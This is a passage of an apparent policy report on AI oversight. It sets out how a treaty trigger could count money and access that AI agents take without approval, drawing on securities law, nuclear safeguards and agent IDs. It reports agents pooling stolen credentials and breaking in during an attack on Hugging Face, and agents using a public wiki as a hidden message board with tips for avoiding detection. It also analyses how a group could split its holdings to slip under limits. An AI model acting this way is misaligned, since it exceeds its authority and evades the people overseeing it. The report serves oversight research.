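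Weights are more useful for the other purpose, gathering evidence about a model. Of the 7,200 instances of M, 200 joined the pool (2.8 percent), compared with 200 of the 201 instances of Q. By this rate Q looks far worse than M, although M looks far worse in dollars. But the 200 instances of Q are not 200 independent pieces of evidence, since members may have recruited each other or had jobs that made pooling unusually attractive.

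The same-effect rule is convenient because nobody needs to know who the instances are or whether they talk to each other. Its weakness is that the total depends on how someone describes the effect. If the 6,000 customers' instances rent chips from 20 cloud companies in equal numbers, the total is $3 million for "renting chips" but $150,000 for "renting chips from one company." A treaty would have to fix the description in advance, or each party would choose the description that halted its rival.

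### When the law treats several investors as one

American investors, like the pool, have a reason to split their holdings. Anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a public company's shares must disclose it, so four allies who want to take over a company might buy 4 percent each to avoid disclosure. Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1968, therefore treats people who act as a group to acquire, hold or dispose of a company's shares as one person who owns all the members' shares.

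*Morales v. Quintel Entertainment, Inc.* (2001), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, shows how a court looks for such a group. Peter Stolz and two business partners received shares in Quintel when they sold it their company's half of a joint venture. Stolz had less than 2.5 percent of Quintel, but the three together had over 18 percent. He bought Quintel shares 40 times and sold them 51 times in less than two years. A shareholder with more than 10 percent of a company must give it any profit from buying and selling its shares within six months, whatever the motive. Stolz was therefore liable only if his partners' shares counted as his.

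The trial judge ruled for Stolz, partly because nothing suggested that the three wanted control of Quintel. The appeals court sent the case back. It held that a group needs an agreement to act together, but that the agreement can be informal and need not aim at control, and that circumstantial evidence can prove it. The partners had accepted the same restrictions on selling their shares, and they had filed a joint report that marked Stolz as a member of a group.

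Similar behaviour alone isn't enough to make investors a group whose holdings are added together. In *Litzler v. CC Investments, L.D.C* (2006), a federal trial court in New York ruled for investors who had responded separately to a company seeking funding, although they shared a lawyer in the negotiations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later proposed a rule under which investors would be a group if they "act as" one. It left that wording out of the final rules and issued guidance instead, according to Thompson Coburn's *Final rules issued amending SEC Schedules 13D and 13G* (2023). Under the guidance, part of the SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023), whether investors form a group depends on all the relevant facts. Similar actions by several investors are "not conclusive", and there must still be some concerted action or informal agreement. The Committee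 on Capital Markets Regulation quotes the guidance in its *Letter to SEC on investor group status* and complains that even this erodes the older requirement of an agreement.

By this standard, some of the agents in AISI's tests might count as a group. One of them publicly offered to collaborate, and others accepted by using its accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol's use of the token is a weaker case if the model merely came across it, because finding a token involves no agreement with whoever left it.

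Securities law also generally treats a person with the right to acquire shares within 60 days as already owning them, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Group Formation Risks for Institutional Investors* (2026). A similar rule for AI agents would treat an orchestrating instance as holding any money it can call back from its subagents, but the period for software should probably be minutes or hours.

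Commodity traders face a broader rule. The United States limits how many futures contracts in certain commodities one speculator may hold, and regulation 17 CFR 150.4 determines whose contracts count together. A trader must generally add the positions in any account he controls or owns at least 10 percent of. People who trade under an express or implied agreement count as one trader. Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts, and a trader with 200 owns a tenth of a trading company with 900. The regulation normally adds all 900 to his 200, not just his tenth, so his total is 1,100 and he is over the limit.

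A trader can seek to have his positions counted separately from a company's by showing that the two are independent. For example, they must not know each other's trading decisions, and they must use separately developed trading systems. A halt trigger could use a similar rule. All instances working for one principal would count together unless the principal showed that they had separate budgets and no access to each other's records. The burden of proof would then fall on the principal, who has the best information.

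The test of separately developed systems, which two copies of model M could never pass, applies only when some ownership or control already connects the two traders. The regulation also requires a person to add up positions in several funds with substantially identical strategies, even if that person's stake in each is small, but one person must still hold or control those positions. Unrelated traders who buy the same software don't have to add their positions together. So even in the law that gives similarity the most weight, similarity strengthens an existing link but doesn't create one. The same approach would keep the 6,000 customers' instances separate and make it harder for the firm to claim that its 1,000 copies were independent.

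The AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues propose would deal with part of the problem. Each company would own money and computing power, and any act on its behalf would need its digital certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because an AI with different goals could take the company's assets. A regulator could then add up everything controlled through a certificate. But the trigger would still need a rule for groups, because two such companies could make an informal agreement, as two shareholders can, and instances outside the system would have no certificate to check.

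### Many small acts and one large breach

A halt agreement would probably be between states, so international law's rules for adding up small acts matter here. Article 15 of the articles on state responsibility, adopted by the United Nations' International Law Commission in 2001, covers series of acts that are wrongful when taken together, such as a policy of apartheid. It calls these composite acts. The breach occurs when the state commits the act that completes the series, and it then extends back to the first act.

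Suppose a treaty prohibited a group of AI instances from spending more than $100,000 in total without permission, and a group made unauthorised chip rentals of $200 each. The 501st rental would complete the breach, but under Article 15 the breach would date from the first, so investigators would have grounds to ask for records from the whole period. Article 15 would not apply if the treaty prohibited only single expenditures above $100,000, because the obligation itself must concern the aggregate. The article also covers only the conduct of one state. If 501 unrelated businesses in a dozen countries were each responsible for one rental, no state would have committed the series.

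Adding up small acts is more controversial when the total could be used to justify war. The UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and the International Court of Justice has held that minor uses of force don't qualify. Some states that suffered many small raids have argued that the raids should count together. The Court has not settled the question. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), it found that a series of incidents in the Persian Gulf did not amount to an armed attack on the United States, even taken together. In a 2005 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, it left open whether a series of attacks could be counted together, because the attacks weren't attributable to the Congo anyway.

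Critics of the doctrine worry that a government could collect minor grievances until they seemed to justify a major war. Supporters reply that without it, an attacker could do unlimited damage a little at a time. Drafters of a halt trigger face much the same disagreement, though a mistaken halt is far less harmful than a mistaken war.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre set out how international law applies to cyber operations, accepts a version of the doctrine. Under the manual, a state could treat several small cyber operations as one armed attack if they are related, together reach the necessary scale, and come from the same source or from sources acting in concert. France's defence ministry took a similar position in 2019. The manual doesn't bind any state, but its conditions are a useful check on the same-effect rule because they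 require a common source or coordination as well as sufficient scale.

### Copies that make the same choice

All of these tests would miss instances that make the same choice without agreeing to. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied how such instances affect a shared resource. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to request one unit of a resource such as electricity, without communicating or knowing that the others were AIs. An agent scored a point if it made a request and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it held back and there was not enough. Otherwise it lost a point.

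With four agents and two units, requests would exceed supply in 31 percent of rounds if each agent tossed a coin to decide whether to make a request. Requests actually exceeded supply in 54 percent of rounds with smaller models and 72.5 percent with larger ones. Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models reason alike and so make the same choices. They acknowledge that other differences between the runs, such as the personalities in the agents' instructions, may explain part of the gap.

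Overloads can happen even when the agents choose independently. If each of the four independently made a request in 74 percent of rounds, they would also overload the resource about 72.5 percent of the time. In another of the experiments, three agents with optimistic instructions overloaded a single unit in 89 percent of rounds because they asked too often, although their choices were almost uncorrelated from one round to the next. An overload is therefore evidence that the agents have similar habits, but poor evidence that they coordinate.

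*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, also by Johnson, leaves it unclear whether similar weights make overloads worse. Identical models did better than mixed ones under scarcity, but Johnson calculated the figure for identical models by assuming that each made an independent random choice at a rate matched to the supply, so the comparison doesn't test whether real copies would synchronise. When he let identical models adapt to their results, they formed herds and did worst of all under scarcity.

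In both studies, an agent that requests a unit would prefer the others to hold back, so the agents are competing even though they make the same choice. The sum of their requests measures the strain on the resource, which a grid operator needs to know. But that total isn't power that anyone could direct, so a trigger for power-seeking should not count it.

The case is harder when copies all buy one company's shares because each predicts that the others will. Investors who did this without an agreement would probably not be a group under section 13(d). But the copies can achieve what an agreement would have achieved without making one, so a drafter could reasonably treat their reliance on each other as coordination if investigators can prove it.

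### Control that nobody took

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less leverage over them.

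Each step can be sensible on its own. A company that lets AI manage its purchasing may save money, and its competitors may have to do the same to survive. The effects can also reinforce each other across institutions. For example, companies that depend less on workers could use their profits to influence laws, and a government that collects more tax from AI companies than from wages may give wage earners less attention. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become irreversible.

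Suppose 10,000 companies each authorise one instance to decide how to spend $500,000 a year. Together the instances direct $5 billion. Adding by principal gives $500,000 for each company, and no instances form a group under the coordination rule. If a trigger counts only what instances take without permission, the total is zero. The total is $5 billion only under the same-effect rule, or under the same-weights rule if all the companies use one model.

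One reason to count the $5 billion is that people could lose as much control this way as through a conspiracy. It may also be easier to act early, while companies still employ people who know how to do the purchasing. The 10,000 instances also might not stay separate, since one update from their developer could change how all of them spend, and instances that have never coordinated could start to.

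The objection is that no single actor holds the total. No instance can spend the $5 billion or agree to give it up, and shutting one down returns only one company's decisions to people. The total also doesn't show whether any AI system seeks power, since every company could be using ordinary, obedient software. If the total triggered a halt, a developer would have to stop training because its customers had made thousands of lawful choices. The halt might slow the process by delaying more capable replacements for people, but the existing instances would keep making the same decisions.

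The objection doesn't show that the total is harmless. A city can measure smog and restrict exhaust fumes even though no driver controls the total and drivers didn't conspire to produce it. But the objection does suggest measuring something other than dollars. A purchasing manager who reviews an instance's orders every week and can overrule them has given up much less control than one who has dismissed the staff who understood the orders, even if both instances spend $500,000. A government worried about gradual disempowerment would learn more by measuring what share of important decisions people could still take back, and how long that would take. If that share fell too low in hospitals or banking, the government could require those institutions to keep enough trained staff to run without AI.

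## Tracing instances and measuring their total

To add up a group's holdings, a regulator has to find out which instances acquired them and which belong to the group. Those records are usually split among several companies. For a large population, the regulator could instead estimate the total without tracing individual instances, much as nuclear inspectors can discover that plutonium is missing from a plant without knowing who took it.

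### Five links from an act to a group

Suppose a hospital discovers that someone has used its cloud account to rent $200 worth of AI chips. Investigators who suspect an AI agent would have to trace the rental to an instance, then identify the instance's model, its host (whoever runs the computers it ran on), and any group it belonged to. They would also have to connect the host to a customer and the customer to a principal.

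| Link | Who usually has the record | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Act to instance | The victim and the developer | Missing or altered logs |
| Instance to model and host | The developer or cloud company | Open-weight models on private computers |
| Host to customer | The cloud company and payment company | Stolen or shared accounts |
| Customer to principal | The business that sells the AI service | Several layers of resellers |
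| Instance to group | Whoever runs the channel the instances use | An unknown channel, or no messages at all |

The evidence linking an action to the agents behind it can be split between organisations. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company had traces on its servers and OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' reasoning, but it took days to connect the two.

Open-weight models remove the developer's half, because the developer has no logs of copies that other people run. A cloud company may know that a customer rented its chips without knowing which model ran on them. Stolen credentials lead investigators to the wrong party, as in the chip rental, where the cloud company's records would name the hospital.

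The best evidence of a group of agents may be held by someone unconnected to AI. ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* reports a claim by a research group, the Nightingale Collective, that OpenAI agents began using a German programmers' wiki as a message board in May 2026. The agents reportedly made 15,000 edits and shared tips on avoiding detection. OpenAI said it couldn't respond in substance because it had not seen the research. If the claim is right, the wiki's edit history was the main public record of the agents' activity.

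Investigators also have to get each record before someone deletes it. If the hospital is in Singapore, the chips are in Germany and the reseller is in Brazil, investigators may need legal help from three governments to trace an instance that ran for twenty minutes.

Adding by principal needs only the first four of the five links in the table, while adding by coordination needs only the links from act to instance and from instance to group. If investigators could establish each link 90 percent of the time, and failures were unrelated, they could assign about 66 percent of holdings to a principal and 81 percent to a group. For a group with $200,000, they could assign about $131,000 to a principal or $162,000 to the group. But proving coordination is probably harder than looking up a customer's name, so the advantage of adding by coordination may disappear in practice.

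### Identifiers for instances

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance an ID, like an aircraft's tail number. The ID would contain a unique string and information about the instance, such as past incidents and the IDs of any instances that started it or that it started.

In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user has an agent make scam phone calls through many subagents, which may run on several companies' services. The phone company stores each subagent's ID with the call record. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from the subagents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so in this case IDs might only save time.

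An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in a company's name, or attach a genuine ID to the wrong instance. Existing encryption and digital signatures deal fairly well with alteration and forgery. Preventing misuse of a genuine ID requires tying it to the instance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a Google Cloud service that ties each agent's credentials to the computing environment where the agent runs, so that a thief can't use them elsewhere. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, which lets a website check that a request came from that agent.

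These measures protect an agent's own credentials, but they don't stop an agent from using a person's stolen password. An agent that logs in as a hospital employee has a strong reason not to show an ID. A website could require an ID from any visitor that fails a test for being human, but software has become good at passing such tests.

Some links between parent and child instances may also go unrecorded. If a user copies text from one instance into a new one, the company running them may not notice. The company could look for similar text across a user's conversations, but Chan and colleagues think such intrusive monitoring may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. People who run their own agents may have no company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited experiments, in which a service might slow down agents without IDs but not exclude them.

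Later proposals add details. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes identity binding, which means verifying a person's or company's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, without necessarily making the name public. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends IDs that distinguish identical copies, along with logs of every message and task that one agent hands to another. Those logs would be particularly useful for adding up the holdings of agents that coordinate.

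*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that permanent credentials are impractical for short-lived instances. These instances therefore need temporary credentials. A temporary credential can still leave a lasting record if someone stores it. But a lasting record of what people's agents do would reveal a great deal about those people, and Chan and colleagues warn that hackers or overreaching governments could obtain it.

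### Customer checks and companies run by AIs

Cloud companies could strengthen the link from host to customer by verifying who rents their chips, as banks verify who opens an account. The US Commerce Department proposed requiring this for foreign customers in January 2024. Such checks would make it harder for an agent to rent chips under an invented name. They would do little about the 1,000 unauthorised rentals of $200 each, because each was made on a genuine business's account.

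Arbel and colleagues propose going further with the algorithmic corporation, a company owned by people and run by AIs. A public registry would list the company's owners and public key. The AI in charge would hold the matching private key, a secret code for signing in the company's name. A bank could check a signature against the registry in milliseconds. The AI could also give each subagent a token with narrower powers. If a token allowed purchases of up to $100, the bank would refuse a $101 purchase.

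Because every action would carry a signature, investigators could trace it to the company and its owners even after the subagents had vanished. They wouldn't have to decide how many agents were involved.

The weakness is that an intruder doesn't present its certificate. A router that accepts a default password, like those in the home network story, won't also check for a company's signature. Arbel and colleagues' best answer is that agents need computing power. If cloud companies sold it only to registered companies, an unregistered agent would have trouble buying any. It could still try to steal some, as with the hospital's account.

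A group could also divide its holdings among many companies. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage this. But if each company cost $500 to set up, using 501 companies instead of one to hold $5 million would cost an extra $250,000, or 5 percent of the money, which might be worth paying to avoid a halt. The list of owners is a better safeguard, because a regulator could add up the holdings of all the companies with the same owner. To evade that check, the group would have to recruit hundreds of people to act as owners.

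Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough agents would use such companies voluntarily. Some agents may lie about who they are, some businesses would rather not know, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand. Arbel and colleagues therefore want laws that require AI agents taking significant economic actions to register, and businesses to check the registration, with penalties such as joint liability for businesses that don't check. A milder version would start with high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

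### Adoption by late 2026

Most of the working systems in late 2026 were commercial products, such as the Google Cloud service and a similar one from Alibaba Cloud. Governments were mainly writing guidance and standards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that China's internet regulator had called for a central registry of agents, and that a Chinese standards committee was developing identity codes that would cover individual instances. The United States had started an initiative on agent standards, and Singapore's guidance recommended tracking the behaviour of individual agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the field's standards and rules are changing rapidly, so these arrangements may soon change.

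The EU requires registration of certain high-risk AI systems, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that this requirement probably leaves out most agents. The registry also doesn't connect an entry to what the system does once it is running, so a regulator could look up a system without learning how many instances exist or what they hold.

Estonia went furthest towards a national code for agents, although its plan shrank. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) announced in June that agents would be able to act for people, companies or organisations within verifiable limits. By October, the bill let only private individuals register agents, and only one each, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. The code would belong to the person and show when a machine was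 acting for them. Cybernetica, which helped build Estonia's digital government, objected that registration achieves nothing unless the agent also has a secure way to prove its identity. The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, according to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026), but parliament still had to pass it.

Such a code would help a regulator add up each principal's holdings. It would be less useful for counting instances, because an agent and its seventeen subagents could presumably all act under one code.

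Argentina's government proposed something closer to the algorithmic corporation in May 2026, with a bill to allow companies run entirely by AI agents. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, welcomes the idea but criticises the details. An automated company would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name and pay from its assets for harm its agents caused. But the bill would not create a registry of keys or require companies to disclose their owners, so a victim might never discover which company to sue.

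### How nuclear inspectors look for slow losses

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. Under its most comprehensive agreements, diversion includes removing material "for purposes unknown," so inspectors can raise an alarm without first proving that anyone is building a bomb or establishing who took the material.

The IAEA measures losses against a *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. In 1977 the agency's advisers set numerical goals for the quantity to detect, the time allowed, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. They offered the numbers as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

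To look for losses, inspectors draw up a *material balance*. Suppose a plant starts the month with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40. It should have 110 kilograms left. If the inspectors measure 108, the missing 2 kilograms are *material unaccounted for*. Somebody may have stolen them, they may be stuck in the pipes, or one of the measurements may be wrong. Inspectors therefore compare the gap with the error they expect from their instruments. They make their own measurements instead of relying on the plant's, as Nuclear Engineering International explains, and use containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras, as a further check.

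An *abrupt diversion* removes a significant quantity in a short time, while a *protracted diversion* removes it in small amounts over a longer period. Suppose the monthly balance has a typical error of 1 kilogram, and inspectors raise an alarm at three times that, or 3 kilograms. A thief who takes 12 kilograms in March leaves a gap well above the alarm threshold, while one who takes 1 kilogram a month leaves a monthly gap no larger than the typical error.

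Inspectors can catch the slower thief by adding up the losses measured each month. After nine months, 9 kilograms are missing. If each month's error is independent of the others, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error of the total is only √9, or 3, kilograms. The loss has reached the alarm level, but the thief had already taken 8 kilograms a month earlier.

Large plants are harder to check because errors grow with the amount of material. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the annual balance has an error of 1 percent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits the critic Miller's argument that it is reasonable to require effective safeguards to meet the detection goals. By that standard, a balance with an error that large is inadequate on its own.

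A balance also covers only the material that inspectors know about. In the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear material and activities were found in some countries, the IAEA began to look at each country as a whole instead of concentrating on declared facilities. A registry of AI agents would have the same limitation, because even perfect accounts for every registered instance would give no information about the unregistered ones.

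### Ten thousand instances with $50 each

A regulator of agents would look for extra resources, whereas nuclear inspectors look for missing material. Suppose an instance receives $2,000 from its principal, spends $1,500 on the family's holiday and has $550 left. It should have $500, so $50 is unexplained.

Transfers within the group don't affect the total. If one instance secretly sends $300 to another, the sender's balance is $300 too low and the recipient's is $300 too high, so the errors cancel. The method also works for chip-hours, but not for passwords, because copying a password doesn't reduce anyone's balance. For short-lived instances, someone would have to record the closing balance before the instance disappeared.

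Suppose that 10,000 instances each hold $50 they shouldn't have, and that the error in measuring each instance's money has a standard deviation of $500. Late refunds and changing prices could easily cause errors that large. For a single instance, the $50 is only a tenth of the standard deviation, so nobody could distinguish it from a late refund.

Together, the 10,000 instances hold 10,000 × $50, or $500,000, in unexplained money. If the errors are independent, some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The error of the total then grows only with the square root of the number of instances, to √10,000 × $500, or $50,000. The unexplained money is ten times that error, which is far too much to be chance.

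For n instances, the ratio of unexplained money to error is

(n × 50) / (√n × 500) = 0.1 × √n

If the alarm is set at three times the error, the total from 900 instances would just reach the alarm level, and errors would push the measured total below it about half the time. A 95 percent chance of detection would require about 2,160 instances. Taking small amounts from more places therefore makes the group as a whole easier to detect, provided that the errors are independent.

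### A shared error of $20

Errors are often not independent. Suppose the developer gives every instance a $20 credit, and the accounting software leaves it out. Each instance then appears to have $20 more than it should. This is a *bias*, an error that pushes every measurement in the same direction. It doesn't cancel when the regulator adds up the instances, so it raises the total for 10,000 instances by $200,000.

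The measured total would be about $700,000 instead of $500,000. The bias would matter more if no instance had taken anything, because the measured total would still be about $200,000. That is four times the random error of $50,000, so a regulator who didn't know about the credit would raise a false alarm. A bias in the other direction could hide real losses.

Measuring more instances doesn't reduce the bias per instance. With a million instances, the random error of the total is $500,000, or 50 cents per instance, but the bias is $20 million, still $20 per instance. A group that took $10 through each instance would gain $10 million, and a bias of $20 million could hide that gain.

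A regulator who knows that some bias exists, but not how large it is or in which direction, has to treat it as part of the uncertainty. If its typical size is $20, the error of the total is

√[(√n × 500)² + (n × 20)²]

For 10,000 instances, the error is about $206,000. The $500,000 total is then 2.4 times the error instead of ten times, too little to trigger an alarm set at three times the error. Adding more instances with $50 each can never raise the ratio above 50/20, or 2.5. Above 625 instances, bias is the larger part of the error, so for the populations that matter here, finding shared errors is more useful than measuring each instance a little more precisely.

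One remedy is to audit a small sample thoroughly. Suppose auditors choose 400 of the 10,000 instances at random and trace every payment, which cuts the typical error to $100 per instance and removes the bias. Their estimate of the average would typically be off by $100/√400, or $5, and their estimate of the total by $50,000. The rough measurement of all 10,000 would have had the same error without bias. But this works well only if the money is spread evenly. If 100 instances held $5,000 each, the sample would include about four of them, and the estimated total could easily be wrong by half.

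### Ten thousand separate tests

The regulator could instead test every instance separately, as a per-instance trigger does. This would work for the 100 instances with $5,000 each, because each holds ten times the measurement error. It works badly when the money is spread thinly, because false alarms outnumber real signals. The figures below assume the original error of $500, no bias, and normally distributed errors.

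| Unexplained money that sets off an alarm | Expected alarms if no instance took anything | Expected alarms if all 10,000 took $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 228 | 287 |
| $1,500 | 14 | 19 |
| $2,210 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

With an alarm threshold of $1,500, three times the error, the chance of a false alarm is only about 1 in 740 for each instance, but with 10,000 instances the regulator should expect about 14. If every instance had taken $50, it should expect about 19 alarms. The number varies by about four from one round of tests to the next, so the regulator could hardly tell the two situations apart. Repeating the tests daily with fresh errors would produce about 4,900 false alarms a year, and frontier training would never restart if any one of them could halt it.

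Raising the alarm level to $2,210 reduces the chance of any false alarm in a round to about 5 percent, but an instance could then take $2,000 and usually go undetected. A single test of the total, with the alarm level set at three times the total's error, has a false-alarm chance of about 1 in 740 for the whole population and would almost certainly detect the $500,000. It would not show which instances had the money, so investigators would still need the chain of attribution.

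False alarms multiply again if the regulator searches for suspicious groups. Ten thousand instances form about 50 million pairs, so a test that wrongly flags one pair in a million would flag about 50 innocent pairs. There are far more possible groups of three or four. A regulator that checks enough groups will find one with a large unexplained total by chance. It could reduce this risk by choosing the groups before looking at the balances, for example from logs of which instances had exchanged messages or credentials.

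## A trigger that counts both single instances and groups

A limit on each instance misses a group that divides its holdings among its members, while a limit on the total held by all instances could halt training just because a product sold well. A drafter could combine a limit on instances with a limit on groups, and base the response on the strength of the evidence. The trigger described here is only an illustration and uses round numbers to make its parts easy to compare.

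### Four parts

The trigger counts only the money and access that instances take, or pool with each other, without their principals' approval. There are three possible responses. In an inquiry, investigators preserve the logs and find out what happened. In a suspension, developers, cloud companies and payment companies stop the instances and freeze what they hold. In a halt, developers stop training new models.

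| Part | Limit | Time window | Evidence | First response | What would justify a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single instance | $10,000, or control of one computer belonging to another organisation | 90 days | The instance's accounts and logs | Suspend the instance | The model does the same in repeat tests |
| Group | $100,000 in total, or 25 such computers | 90 days | Messages, shared credentials, or a system that directs the members | Suspend the members | Clear evidence that they took or used the holdings together |
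| Growth | An unauthorised group gains more members than it loses | One day | The dates when members joined and left | Suspend the group and close its channels | Growth continues for three days despite the suspension |
| Evasion | Any deliberate splitting | None | Instructions, messages, or tests under different limits | Inquiry | Nothing, unless another part applies |

Suspending one instance causes little disruption, so an instance that takes $12,000 loses its access at once. Halting all copies depends on whether the others would do the same. Investigators might give the model the same job 100 times and recommend a halt if it took money without permission in five or more runs. If an instance passes its wallet to a successor, the successor inherits its total, so restarting doesn't reset the 90-day period.

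A group of 1,000 instances reaches the $100,000 group limit if each takes $100. The trigger sets no minimum average per instance, because a group could evade one by splitting the money among more instances. The group limit is ten times the $10,000 limit for one instance because small errors add up. If 1,000 subagents on an honest purchasing job each overspend by $20, together they have taken $20,000.

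The higher group limit leaves a gap. Eleven instances could take $9,000 each, or $99,000 in total, without reaching either limit, and the rule against evasion would cover them only if they split the money deliberately. A drafter could narrow the gap by lowering the group limit, but investigators would then spend more time on honest mistakes.

Evidence that an agent belongs to a group will vary in quality. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name. Nineteen agents then published cryptographic keys and sent 429 signed messages in one day, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Signatures like these would help investigators work out which agent wrote each message, but most groups probably won't leave such good records.

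The growth test doesn't require investigators to estimate the value of what the group holds, but they do have to count its members carefully. If they find 50 members on Monday and 100 more on Tuesday, the group may have had 150 all along. They should date each member from when it joined, not from when they found it. A member can also leave without being shut down. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the spread of misbehaviour among agents to an epidemic, in which some agents recover. Investigators should count an agent that returns to its assigned task as having left the group.

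Suppose 40 members join a group each day and 25 leave. If members come and go independently, chance would typically move the daily difference by about √65, or 8, so a gain of 15 in one day is suggestive but not conclusive. Over three days the gain is 45 and the typical chance variation is about 14, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If members arrived in batches, the count would be less certain.

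Closing a group's channel may not break up the group. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares two incidents in which OpenAI agents with unrelated tasks had no approved way to coordinate. Both times, the agents gathered on whatever channel remained. Counting a group therefore requires tracking its members from one channel to the next.

Forming an unauthorised group shouldn't be enough to trigger a halt, because agents may do it often. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), researchers ran 70 instances of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on an offline network. A note told some of them that a key they needed had gone to another agent by mistake. As at Hugging Face, agents that couldn't finish their tasks asked for help on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. The researchers did not try to recreate the break-in that followed in the Hugging Face case, because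 it depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems.

### The pool, the firm and the customers

The trigger gives different results for the three largest sets of instances in the worked population.

| Part | 400 instances that pool credentials | One firm's 1,000 instances | 6,000 unrelated customers' instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single instance | Not reached | Nothing to count | Nothing to count |
| Group | Reached once investigators can link 100 members | Nothing to count | Not a group |
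| Growth | Applies if the pool is still recruiting | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Evasion | Applies if members kept their amounts small on purpose | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Response | Suspend the pool and investigate | None | None |

If the pool turns out to have an innocent purpose, the suspension can end as soon as the members' principals approve the pool. The firm's instances would start to count if they spent money on something the firm had not approved.

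### What to halt when the group is mixed

A suspension can cover the whole pool only if several companies act. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. In a mixed group, each developer's switch would shut down only its own model. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes a security executive who thinks a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today." Another executive suggests dividing a company's agents into small groups, each with an identity whose access the company can revoke. A suspension order should therefore also go to the cloud and payment companies that give the group's agents access.

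A halt has to apply to a model's training, and a group of instances has no training run of its own. If one member of the group were enough to halt its developer's training, a company could stop a rival by enrolling a few copies of the rival's model. If only the model with the most members counted, the halt might miss the model that organised the group. A model's share of the group can also mislead, because it depends on which instances were available to recruit. GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5 percent of the Hugging Face attackers, but that doesn't show it was less willing to join than the research model.

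Investigators could learn more by recreating the situation with 400 instances of M, then 400 of Q, then the original mixture. If a pool forms with M alone but not with Q alone, M's developer should halt and Q's can continue. If a pool forms only with the mixture, neither model causes it alone, and keeping the two models' agents from sharing credentials would be a more direct remedy than halting either developer.

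*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) distinguishes between changing the agents and changing the game they play. Changing the agents requires knowing, or reliably controlling, what they will want, which is hard with a large population. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, similarly argue that safety will depend on the environment agents share as well as on building well-behaved models one at a time. If impossible tests and an open channel caused the group to form, the developer should fix both before training resumes, because a new model might respond to them the same way.

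If one principal organised the group, investigators should suspend all that principal's instances, whatever models they use. A halt to training would make sense only if the models followed instructions they should have refused. With open-weight models, the developer can't suspend the copies, so the suspension order has to go to whoever hosts them. Halting that developer's training could at most keep a more capable version from reaching the same users.

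### Thirty thousand agents at one company

Large lawful deployments would exceed almost any limit on total holdings. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. If each had just $4 to spend, together they would exceed $100,000. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem would have reached that amount with $10 each.

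Companies now want their agents to coordinate, so evidence of coordination can't distinguish these deployments from an attack. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* cites the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment, partly inspired by the Hugging Face attack, to find out what similar agents would do if people deliberately gave them a problem worth solving.

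The trigger excludes Anthropic's deployment because it counts only resources that agents hold without approval. Anthropic gave its agents their computing power and access, so these don't count, however many agents share them. The trigger would still apply to the company if the agents took something else.

But this exclusion lets the company decide what counts. Anthropic could tell its agents to use whatever they needed, and nothing they took inside the company would then be unauthorised. Or, after discovering a problem, it could claim it had approved the agents' actions all along. A treaty could require companies to put approvals in writing beforehand, with amounts and purposes, and give a copy to an outside body. Anthropic also couldn't authorise its agents to use another organisation's computers.

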